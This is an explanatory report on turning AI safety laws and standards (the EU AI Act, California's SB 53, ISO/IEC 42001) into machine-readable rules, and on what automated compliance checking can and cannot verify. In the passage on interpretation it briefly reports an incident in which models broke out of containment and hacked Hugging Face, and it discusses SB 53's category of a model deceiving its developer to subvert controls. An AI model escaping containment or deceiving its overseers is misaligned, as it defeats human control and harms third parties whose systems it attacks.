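# Machine-readable AI safety frameworks and standards, and what automated compliance checking can verify

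## What does it mean to make AI safety rules machine-readable?

AI developers work under a growing number of laws, technical standards and company policies, nearly all written in prose for human readers. Making these rules machine-readable means putting them into a form that software can search, compare or apply. The usual aim is automated compliance checking, in which a program determines whether a system or a company meets a requirement.

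Article 4 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, obliges companies that provide or use AI systems to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". A manager would understand this to mean running training that fits what people already know and what they use the system for. A program cannot check compliance until somebody specifies which employees count, what qualifies as a measure and how much is enough. The paragraph, as reworded by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not require companies to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so a program would be wrong to fail a company because its staff scored poorly on a quiz.

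A clause is the smallest part of a framework, standard or law that contains one requirement, permission, definition or exception. Explicitation means spelling out a clause's content (who must do what, when, with what exceptions and what proof) in a form software can process. The degree of explicitation varies. One clause might stay as linked text, which keeps the original wording but adds an identifier, labels and links to related material. Another might become a formal rule, written in a logic or rule language so that software can draw conclusions from it, or an executable test, which measures something or looks it up and returns pass or fail.

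Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that manual compliance cannot keep up with AI systems, because these now combine dozens of models, often from outside suppliers, and change so often that an audit is soon out of date. They also cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could take up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and as much as €400,000 for some types. Both estimates were made before anyone had experience with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which still do not apply. The paper sets design goals for an automated checker that nobody has yet built in full.

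### The texts and their legal force

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all nine expect developers to adopt a safety framework and publish at least part of it.

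California has gone furthest in making companies' safety commitments enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a company's own commitment can become a legal duty. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "large" as having annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California’s SB 53*. The first public accusations came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments that it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

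Management standards cover who is responsible for an organisation's AI work, how staff assess risks, and what records they keep. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. An outside auditor can certify a company against it. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance with no certification. Neither is law, but they can gain some legal weight indirectly because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks.

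A harmonised standard is a European standard that can give those who follow it a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming their system complies with the law. The presumption applies once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries no such presumption. But the harmonised standards for the AI Act are badly late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The European Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a Code of Practice, which offers useful guidance but no presumption of conformity.

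The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. California's SB 53 is much narrower and covers only catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out, and these differ in details that matter to a program. New York allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Illinois requires third-party evaluation of models, while California only requires developers to disclose how much they used it.

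### Taking a clause apart

SB 53's incident-reporting duty is among the clearest in AI safety law, so it is a reasonable example. One sentence of the Act requires a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The table splits that duty into its parts, drawing on the surrounding sections.

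| Part | In SB 53's reporting duty |
|---|---|
| Bearer | A frontier developer: anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Duty or permission | Duty |
| Action | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Condition | The developer has discovered a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models |
| Exception | The developer has declared that it will follow an equivalent federal rule that the Office has designated |
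| Deadline | 15 days from discovery |
| Proof | A report giving the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model |

Filling in such a table exposes gaps that a reader overlooks. The deadline runs from discovery, but the date of discovery is not one of the four items the reporting form must contain. Unless the Office adds that field, software that has only the submitted form cannot check whether the report arrived on time.

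There is also a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must disclose these within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 15-day rule is "subject to" this one, which could mean that the 24-hour disclosure replaces the 15-day report or that both are required. FPF's explainer treats the 24 hours as a shorter deadline for the same report, but the recipient may be a different body. A lawyer can advise a client to do both, but a programmer writing the rule as code has to choose one reading.

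The condition is harder still, because the definition of "critical safety incident" has four alternatives, two of which depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". Checking the 10²⁶ threshold is arithmetic, and the Act specifies that later fine-tuning counts towards it. But a catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and "material" is an open-textured term, meaning that applying it to a new case needs judgement.

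Some clauses don't fit neatly into categories such as duty or permission. For example, SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. Encoding this clause as a permission would lose the encouragement.

### Rules, facts and interpretation

An automated compliance check takes in rules, facts about the system or company, and an interpretation specifying which facts count as instances of which legal terms. It outputs a verdict of compliant, non-compliant or, in a careful design, undetermined. Marino and Lane describe a simpler model, in which what they call an Inspector takes in information about an AI system and outputs a diagnosis. The function that produces the diagnosis might be a language model, a rule-based program or a suite of tests. Splitting that function into rules and interpretation is useful because the rules, the facts or the interpretation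 can be wrong while the other two are right.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. FPF's explainer lists the scale of harm and the three behaviours as four alternatives. This loses little for a reader who wants the gist, but a programmer who encoded that list would get a rule under which any unsupervised cyberattack by a frontier model poses a catastrophic risk, however small the damage.

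If nobody supplies the fact that shows a violation, the checker labels a non-compliant system compliant, which Marino and Lane consider the worst error a checker can make. The relevant facts include more than technical measurements. A system's intended use determines which of the AI Act's rules apply to it, and open-source status may exempt it from some of them. Facts also go out of date, and some come from suppliers whom the developer has no particular reason to trust. An evidence record, a structured statement of a fact with its source and time, at least makes those weaknesses visible.

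Someone still has to interpret a machine-readable rule. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, so they exclude a hack without such harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deciding whether a breakout like this one fits that description takes judgment, even with a perfect encoding of the statute and a complete log of the incident. A programmer who decided that it did fit would get the opposite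 result from the state's, using the same rules and facts.

Few people seem to have liked the result. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law. These complaints are about the rule itself, so better checking would not resolve them.

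A program could not settle the Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI just by checking whether the assessments are on the website. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments at release, which can appear in a larger document such as a model's system card, and it allows redactions for trade secrets and security. Failing to find a separate file would therefore show very little. The program would still need an interpretation of what OpenAI's framework promised and what would satisfy that promise.

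Marino and Lane rightly want a verdict to contain more than "non-compliant" or a single score. Their checker would identify the faulty dataset, for instance, and the provision it violates, so that a person or another program can repair it. Oddly, they would let the checker return nothing at all when it finds compliance. Given how much they fear false passes, it seems especially important to give reasons for a pass.

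### Readable, executable, compliant

A text is machine-readable if software can parse it, and machine-executable if software can apply it to facts and get a result. EU law is already machine-readable in a limited sense. The entry for the AI Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has a permanent identifier, a signature date and a status field. A program can use this entry to confirm that the Act is in force, but not to determine whether anyone has complied with it.

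People use the phrase "Rules as Code" for work across this whole range, and Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, finds no settled definition of it. Some advocates want governments to draft laws in computer code alongside the prose, while others want only mark-up that readers can trace back to the legislation and that adds no assumptions about how to carry it out. Diver arranges the approaches on a spectrum, from metadata on an unchanged text to laws that a legislature issues as code and the state enforces automatically. Diver thinks it essential to law that people interpret a rule in context when they apply it, and can contest the reading. Projects closer to the automated end displace more of this, because code runs without anyone interpreting it at that moment. Diver's example of the danger is a benefits calculator whose output people treat as legally accurate even when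 it is wrong.

A company can conform to an encoded rule without complying with the law, or comply with the law and still fail the automated check. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". An obvious encoding checks that the last review date is less than a year old, but a company could pass by entering a recent date even if nobody had read the framework. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so software could correctly detect a false statement and still be wrong to report a violation.

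A system gets the presumption of conformity by meeting a harmonised standard. Passing a software version of that standard is enough only if the software encodes the standard correctly.

### Which AI Act duties apply now

An encoded rule can also become outdated when the law changes. In July 2026, the EU amended Article 4 of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The article had required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but it now requires them to take measures to support AI literacy. A checker built on the earlier wording now tests for the wrong requirement.

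The larger change was to the timetable. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and several papers from 2026 still give that date. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. It left most of the other duties unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, stresses that duties that already apply, including those on general-purpose models, continue without a break. The position as of early December 2026 is as follows.

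| Applies from | What applies | In application? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans; AI literacy (reworded July 2026) | Yes |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including most transparency duties | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 | Yes |
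| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | No |

To apply these dates, a program needs a product's sales and design history. A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of its type and model was placed there. Somebody must also interpret "significantly" before a program can check whether the duties apply.

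## How much of a clause should be made explicit?

When a clause contains an open-textured word such as "significantly", a program can still use the dates, names and cross-references around it, while a person interprets the word itself. Somebody therefore has to choose a level of explicitation for each clause, meaning how far to take it from plain text towards an executable test. Standards bodies and legal technologists have published scales of these levels.

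### The published scales

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) run a joint programme called SMART ("Standards Machine Applicable Readable and Transferable"), which has a five-level scale. Level 0 is paper, and level 1 is a digital document such as a PDF. At level 2 the document is in XML, a format that labels its parts, so software can extract a chapter or a table, but the labels don't describe what the content means. At level 3 they do, so software can tell a requirement from a recommendation. At level 4 software can interpret the content and use it. The *IEC-ISO SMART FAQ* (2022) counts only levels 3 and 4 as SMART.

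Descriptions of the upper levels don't quite agree. IEC's *Smart Standards* (2023) calls level 3 "machine readable and executable content", but the features it lists there are definitions, synonyms and links, which only help software find and match clauses. Its level 4 is a network of clauses that software can query from different angles. In *Scenarios for Digitizing Standardization and Standards* (2021), Czarny, Diemer and colleagues describe a more ambitious level 4, at which machines implement a standard directly and make complex decisions automatically. A company that buys a "level 4" standard could therefore get either a database to query or a system that makes decisions automatically.

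That white paper, from the German standards bodies DIN and DKE, adds a level 5, "machine-controllable content". At this level, machines amend the standard, and the standards bodies' channels publish the result after an automatic review. The paper ties this to artificial general intelligence and treats it as theoretically possible within ten years. Level 5 concerns who writes the rules rather than how explicit they are. It would also complicate compliance checking, because a developer would have to know which version of a rule applied on a given day.

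For legislation, *Rules as code* (Wong, 2020) sets out a scale of seven levels above paper for projects that turn laws into software. Level 1 covers scans, web pages and specialised legal document formats. At level 2 a programmer has built the rules into an application, as in the American tax program TurboTax. At level 3 a general-purpose rule engine reads the rules from a separate layer, so people can change a rule without rebuilding the application. Level 4 concerns ontologies, the formal vocabularies that define what counts as what. At level 5 software generates the legal prose from the code, and at level 6 tools search the rules for mistakes and loopholes. At level 7 everyone expects laws and contracts to come as code.

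Only the lower part of Wong's scale measures how far a text has been converted. The upper part also covers components, tools and social habits. Wong's level numbers also don't match SMART's. TurboTax, at Wong's level 2, calculates a tax bill, while a SMART standard at level 3 doesn't calculate anything. The table therefore matches the two scales only approximately.

| Form of the clause | SMART level | Wong's level |
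|---|---|---|
| Paper | 0 | 0 |
| Scan, PDF or web page | 1 | 1.0 and 1.1 |
| Document with its structure marked up | 2 | 1.2 |
| Linked text in which software can identify each requirement | 3 | No direct equivalent |
| Formal rule or executable test | 4 | 2 and 3 |

Wong limits the scale to "relatively black-and-white" rules, such as a cap on the number and height of a house's storeys, and leaves out the broader principles that courts develop. AI safety laws contain both kinds, often in the same sentence.

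### Where SMART stands in 2026

In 2022 ISO and IEC planned to have several tested solutions by the end of 2024. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the AI Act's harmonised standards, have a parallel project that aims for level 3. The project's drafting tool became available in January 2025, according to CEN and CENELEC's *SMART Standards*. In March 2026 CEN and CENELEC announced in *Transforming European Standards with SMART* that the groups that started using the tool in January 2025 can now publish their work.

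Neither the European nor the international bodies appear to have issued any AI standard above level 2. The European project limits how many standards it takes on because each one still needs manual work. Its scope, as set in 2025, also excludes harmonised standards and European adoptions of international ones. This rules out the standards that will carry a presumption of conformity under the AI Act and any European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC say they are preparing the tool for harmonised standards but give no date.

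Companies that want these texts in a more usable form will have to do the conversion themselves. According to DKE's *The Future of Standards*, staff copy small sections out of PDFs into their own systems and interpret the ambiguities as they go, and different organisations repeat the same work for years.

SMART drafting may also affect what standards require. CEN and CENELEC want provisions to be "smart" in the management sense as well, meaning specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-bound. This would help anyone writing a checker, but it could also lead committees to require whatever is easy to measure. That is a real risk in AI safety because good measurements of safety are scarce.

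### One clause at every level

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents shows what each conversion adds. Suppose a frontier model does something worrying on 1 March and the developer's monitoring system raises an alert on 3 March. Staff investigate and conclude on 9 March that it was a critical safety incident. The developer reports it to California's Office of Emergency Services on 20 March. Is the report late?

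The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". If the bill is only available as a PDF, software can find and display that requirement. A lawyer has to do everything else, starting with working out what the developer knew on a given date.

As linked text, the sentence keeps its wording and gains an identifier (section 22757.13(c)(1) of the state's Business and Professions Code) and a label marking it as a duty. It links to the definitions it uses, the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, the federal alternative and the penalty. A reader who follows the penalty link finds that every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to large ones. The word "discovering" has no link because the Act doesn't define it. With these links, software can list every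 clause that needs review if the definition of "frontier model" changes, but it still can't tell whether a report was late.

The next step is to put the content into structured fields:

```
id:          22757.13(c)(1)
type:        duty
bearer:      frontier developer
action:      report critical safety incident
recipient:   Office of Emergency Services
clock_from:  discovery of the incident
limit:       15 days
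see_also:    22757.13(c)(2), 22757.13(i)
```

With fields like these for several states, a program could sort reporting duties by deadline or recipient. The fields must be filled in carefully, because even official summaries can get details wrong. The synopsis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the limit as 15 days from the incident, but the itemised summary later in the same document correctly counts from discovery. Using the synopsis to fill in the "clock_from" field would encode a stricter law than the one California passed.

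A formal rule states the same content so that software can draw a conclusion from it:

```
IF    D is a frontier developer
AND   E is a critical safety incident involving one of D's frontier models
AND   D discovered E on day T
AND   D has not opted into a designated federal rule
THEN  D must report E to the Office of Emergency Services by day T + 15
```

This version treats the 24-hour disclosure as an additional duty, which is one of two plausible readings. Its fourth line also oversimplifies the federal alternative by only switching off the state duty. Under SB 53, a developer that opts into a designated federal rule and then breaks it also violates the California law, so a complete encoding would replace the state duty with the federal one.

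An executable test fetches the two dates and calculates the time between them. It might take the discovery date from the developer's incident log and the filing date from the state reporting portal's receipt. The result depends on which event the log records as the discovery.

| Event that starts the clock | Date | Deadline | Report filed on 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident itself (the committee synopsis's version) | 1 March | 16 March | Late |
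| Discovery, dated to the alert | 3 March | 18 March | Late |
| Discovery, dated to the investigation's finding | 9 March | 24 March | On time |

The encoding specifies how to calculate each deadline, except for whether the day of discovery counts. SB 53 doesn't specify this, but the choice moves each deadline by only one day and changes none of the results above.

Both 3 March and 9 March are defensible discovery dates. The developer has to discover a critical safety incident, and on 3 March it had discovered only an alert. The developer is also asked on the reporting form why the incident qualifies, and it may not have been able to answer until 9 March. But SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more, which suggests that the legislature expected first reports before all the facts were in. The Act is also to be read liberally to serve its purposes, and its findings describe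 timely reporting as essential. If discovery always waited for a formal finding, a developer could postpone its deadline by investigating slowly. The earlier date seems right if the alert already showed the facts that made the incident critical, but it is much less convincing if the alert was one of hundreds that day.

"Critical safety incident" is just as open to interpretation, and more depends on it, because the deadline applies only to events that qualify. In California's view, July's Hugging Face breakout triggered no deadline.

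The state has its own difficulty in running the test. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal, where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially, but the form need not include the discovery date. Software could still use the incident date to clear some reports. A report filed within 15 days of the incident's start must be on time, because nobody can discover an incident before it happens. The software should mark any later report "undetermined". A program that labeled every later report a violation would repeat the synopsis's mistake. Outsiders cannot run either version of the check, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

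### Why stop at linked text?

A legal formalisation is itself an interpretation of the law, as Libal (2023) argues in *Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning*. The test that dates discovery to 9 March contains a legal opinion, but a user who sees only the result "on time" cannot tell. Linked text keeps the original wording visible, so a reader can see that the date of discovery is open to interpretation.

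It is also easier to check. Formal languages don't allow the ambiguity of legal prose, so an encoding inevitably differs from its source. Libal points out that the greater the difference, the harder the encoding is to validate. He proposes as a standard that a lawyer should be able to take responsibility for a specific formalisation, which is difficult for a lawyer who can't read the code. Wong gives the example of a New Zealand rule on property-tax rebates, rewritten as a formula in Python. Only a Python programmer who has also read the legislation could validate it.

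Encoded clauses also take more work to keep up to date than linked ones. In November 2026 California published recommendations for expanded safety incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdown powers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Practice under the law may change even if the text doesn't. California still has to make basic choices about how to triage incident information, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing the law. An editor can update a linked clause by replacing the sentence and reviewing its links, but when an encoded clause changes, somebody has to work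 out how the new wording affects the logic, revise the code and test it again.

Even linked text requires some interpretation by the editor. Linking the 15-day rule to the 24-hour rule means labeling the link, and "exception to" and "in addition to" imply different obligations. More importantly, linked text leaves the rest of the interpretation to each reader. If fifty companies each have to decide what "discovering" means, they will duplicate work and probably won't all reach the same answer.

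### What full transformation adds

Once a clause is a formal rule, software can derive conclusions that nobody wrote down. Given an incident and a discovery date, it can work out the deadline in every state where the developer operates and identify the earliest. It gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. The IEC report lists further benefits, including fewer human errors and conformity checks on individual products, though these are mostly expectations. The report describes a few industrial pilots, but many of the stakeholders interviewed for it weren't sure what a SMART standard was or how it would help them.

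A shared encoding also saves duplicated work. *Smart development for smart standards* (Breiner, Collard and colleagues at NIST, 2025) gives the example of three engineers who each turn the same requirement into a data format. They are likely to call the same quantity "T_max", "Tmax" and "max_temp", and their systems then can't exchange data without a translation step. The paper proposes putting the format in the standard itself. Wong argues that in law, too, competing vendors may build in different interpretations, so it would be better for a public body to publish an authoritative version.

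The strongest argument for turning clauses into code may be that it improves drafting. Wong notes that writing the code alongside the prose forces people to discuss details earlier. Anyone who had tried to program SB 53's deadline before the bill passed would probably have noticed that the reporting form lacked a discovery date. Drafters can also test a proposed change against sample cases to see which outcomes it alters. In one banking project that Wong mentions, lawyers wrote more than 3,000 such tests, which suggests how thorough and expensive this work can be.

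Linked text is enough for some of these gains, without formal rules. Breiner and colleagues found a circular chain of six definitions in a NIST risk-management standard by mapping which terms its definitions used.

They also warn that errors in standards have more serious consequences, and leave less time for fixes, when the standards feed directly into software. Professional engineers now quietly use their judgement to resolve small conflicts within and between standards, but software does not. It is also much easier to add a computational element to a system than to remove it once other parts rely on it.

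### Choosing clause by clause

For these reasons, Breiner and colleagues would formalise only the core elements of a standard that are clear and stable, leaving contested concepts outside that core and open to competing proposals. They compare two requirements from an international standard for liquid-measuring systems. One forbids any way of bypassing the meter "in normal conditions of use". The other lists the operating conditions that a flow meter's specification must cover, such as temperature and pressure. The list is easy to translate into a data format, but the ban is harder because it depends on what counts as normal.

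Libal expects the vast majority of legal rules to be uncontroversial to formalise, reasoning that most legal disputes have straightforward answers. This argument by analogy doesn't fit AI safety law very well, because a rule can give an easy answer in most cases and still contain a term that nobody can define in advance. SB 53's reporting duty, one of the clearer rules, contains two such terms.

Libal more usefully suggests that, in difficult cases, the encoding should leave a contested element abstract instead of giving it a specific interpretation. Parts of one clause can then be formalized to different degrees. The 15-day rule can be fully formal while "discovery" remains an input that a named person supplies, with reasons. Wong likewise urges designers to leave room for human discretion.

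Five considerations help in deciding how far to take a particular clause.

How much of a clause to make explicit depends mostly on how vague it is. An easy way to assess this is to ask several lawyers to fill in the clause's fields separately. If they agree, the clause is ready for a formal rule. If they disagree about one term, that term should stay as an input. If they disagree about most terms, the clause should stay as linked text.

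A precise clause can still change often. The 10²⁶ threshold that defines a frontier model is clear, but the state will reconsider the definition every year. A programmer can encode it safely by storing the number separately from the logic, so that an update changes only one value.

Each independent yes-or-no exception doubles the number of combinations to test, so three exceptions produce eight cases and ten produce 1,024. Open-ended exceptions are even harder to test because nobody can list all the cases they cover. For example, SB 53 lets developers redact published documents for several reasons, one of which is to comply with any federal or state law.

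An executable test is worth building only if whoever runs it can get the data it needs. That data may not exist, or someone else may hold it. Anyone can look up a model's release date, for example, but the date a developer discovered a problem is recorded in the developer's own logs.

The table applies these four considerations to some of SB 53's other duties as well as the reporting deadline.

| Duty in SB 53 | What decides the level | Suitable level |
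|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's release date and supported languages | Clear wording, public data | Executable test that the information is present |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | Clear arithmetic, two open terms, private data | Formal rule, with a person supplying the discovery date and classifying the incident |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Each developer can set its own dates | Formal rule, with the schedule as an input |
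| Update the safety framework "as appropriate" | No agreed meaning | Linked text |

The last consideration, how serious an error would be, is the hardest to apply. Breiner and colleagues suggest giving priority to ambiguous passages where a misreading would have serious consequences, but those consequences also make a mistaken encoding more dangerous. With the reporting deadline, counting from an alert that turns out not to matter wastes some staff time, whereas counting from too late a date could cost a large developer up to $1 million and leave the state unaware of a dangerous model. A program should therefore count from the earliest plausible date, 3 March, and remind staff well before 18 March. If the report still went in on 20 March, the program should refer the question of whether it was late to a lawyer, with all three dates attached.

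## What can software check when clauses stay as linked text?

When clauses stay as linked text, software can check the records around a clause, such as whether a required document exists and whether anyone has attached evidence. It can't tell whether a developer has obeyed the clause, because nobody has specified what obeying it involves. Companies also use the links to count work done for one standard towards another, which is much riskier than checking records.

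### Building the graph

The method produces a knowledge graph, a store of things and the named links between them. It has four steps.

An editor first splits the text into individual requirements and gives each one a permanent identifier. In *An open knowledge graph-based approach for mapping concepts and requirements*, Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2025) did this with the duties that a draft of the AI Act placed on providers of high-risk systems. They looked for clauses containing "shall" or "shall not" and identified 118 requirements.

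Next, the editor labels the terms in each requirement using an ontology. Hernandez and colleagues built one called TAIR and linked the requirements to 46 terms that the draft defined, such as "provider" and "training data". They also listed 23 terms that seemed to need a definition from elsewhere, including "residual risk" and "human oversight". This second list shows where a standard may have to supply the meaning. At least three terms, including "placing on the market", appear on both lists, an error that software can catch by comparing them.

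The third step links each requirement to related clauses in other texts. Hernandez and colleagues used the template that ISO follows for all its management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. They allowed partial matches, such as when the law requires something of a provider ("must") that the standard only recommends ("should"). They also kept the relations between terms loose, so one term can be broader than another, narrower, or just related. A stricter logic would let software infer more, but they judged the field too unsettled for that, with many competing concepts and few worked cases.

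Finally, the company attaches evidence records. Suppose a bank has built a credit-scoring model, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Part of its graph might look like this:

```
AI Act, Article 10             --applies to-->      credit-scoring model
AI Act, Article 10             --overlaps with-->   ISO/IEC 42001, data controls
ISO/IEC 42001, data controls   --evidenced by-->    data-quality procedure, v3
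data-quality procedure, v3     --approved on-->     12 May 2026
```

The second link is based on *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which pairs Article 10, on data governance, with ISO/IEC 42001's controls on data for AI. A program can report that Article 10 has no directly linked evidence here. It can also follow the second and third links to the bank's procedure, but that procedure is good evidence for Article 10 only if the article and the ISO controls have the same requirements.

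### Describing AI systems in the same terms

The graph also needs a consistent way to describe the AI system. *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) develops two vocabularies for this. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) supplies general categories, such as a risk and its consequences, and VAIR supplies specific terms to put in them. Golpayegani describes a system's intended use in five parts: the domain, the purpose, the AI's capability, who deploys it and who is subject to its outputs. She uses these parts and SHACL, a language for checking graph data against constraints, to determine whether a system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

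*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) presents this information in a one-page summary for people, backed by a more detailed machine-readable version for software. The summary has nine sections, including intended use, human involvement and a risk profile. The paper's example is Proctify, an invented tool that watches students through a webcam during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. In the example, Proctify's provider has recorded that the tool may be less accurate for students with darker skin, and has listed a representative dataset as one of the measures against its risks.

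An auditor could query the card to see whether the provider has recorded any measure that protects students from discrimination. The query would find the dataset, but it would return the same answer if nearly all the faces in it were white, because it only checks whether a measure is recorded.

Golpayegani and colleagues surveyed 23 master's students about AI Cards, some of whom already held notable positions in industry or the public sector. They generally thought the machine-readable version would be useful for automated tools and for structuring the EU's register of AI systems. They gave the framework a usability score of 66 out of 100 and leaned towards thinking users would need technical help. The survey collected opinions after a presentation, so it can't show whether AI Cards make compliance checks more accurate.

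### What a pass means

The table lists the main checks that linked text allows.

| Check | How software does it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A required document exists | Looks for a document of the right type linked to the clause | Whether the document is true |
| Every clause has evidence | Lists clauses with no evidence record | Whether the evidence is sufficient |
| Every control has a reason | Follows links from the control back to a requirement | Whether the control works |
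| Evidence is recent | Compares its date with a limit that somebody has set | Whether the system has changed since |
| Links are still valid after an amendment | Compares the current wording with the wording the editor linked | Whether a changed clause still matches |

A program that checks for amendments by looking only for dead links can miss a change in wording. When the EU reworded the AI Act's literacy duty, Article 4 kept its number, so existing links to it still worked. The graph therefore needs to store the wording behind each link. Even then, software can only flag links for an editor to review.

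A graph can pass all its structural checks and still contain wrong links. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) describes a model of software security with 259 elements, linked to standards, laws and guides. Validation software found no violations when it checked, among other things, that every security objective has at least one practice for achieving it. Farinha treats the accuracy of the links to outside texts as a separate question, and the results on that question were much more mixed.

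Completeness checks have similar limits when they cover an AI agent's operating rules. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file that accompanies an AI agent and specifies what the agent may do, what it must refuse and when it must ask a person. A validator checks that all ten sections are present, that the card's expiry date is later than its start date, and that the log retention period is at least as long as the interval between reviews. It also requires at least one reference each to NIST's AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. Any valid reference is enough, so a card can cite Article 72 of the Act, on monitoring systems after they go on the market, and pass even if the agent's monitoring falls far short of what that article requires.

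Mavračić prints three payment rules from one of the example cards, which is for a banking agent. The agent may pay up to £2,000 to a known payee if the other risk checks are clear. It must ask a person in several situations, such as a high risk score or a payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee. It must refuse if the customer's identity check failed or the payment raises certain other red flags. None of these rules covers a low-risk payment of £3,000 to a known payee. Unless another rule in the card covers it, the agent has no instruction. None of the validator's listed checks tests for such gaps.

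### Are linked clauses equivalent?

A crosswalk is a table that pairs clauses from different texts. NIST runs a programme that publishes these tables in a standard format, and many companies use crosswalks to avoid doing the same work twice. For example, a bank that has passed an ISO audit would want to know which parts of the AI Act it already meets.

Most of the trouble comes from links that don't specify a relationship. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) gives the example of a crosswalk that pairs a standard's control on identity governance with NIST's control on account management. The two controls could be equivalent, they could merely overlap, or one could be a component of the other. The reader has to go back to both documents to find out.

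One recommended method uses set theory to describe how clauses relate. It treats each clause as a set of requirements, and the relationship between two sets determines whether meeting one clause is enough to meet the other.

| Relationship | Does meeting A meet B? | Does meeting B meet A? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B make the same demands | Yes | Yes |
| A makes all of B's demands and more | Yes | No |
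| B makes all of A's demands and more | No | Yes |
| A and B share some demands | No | No |

Only the first row justifies the label "equivalent", and Article 10 and the ISO data controls don't belong in that row. Article 10 requires a high-risk system's training data to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, while ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation manages its AI work. The bank could have a sound company-wide procedure for data quality and an ISO certificate, even though the dataset behind its credit-scoring model contains hardly any recent immigrants. A company with no management system could also build one model on excellent data.

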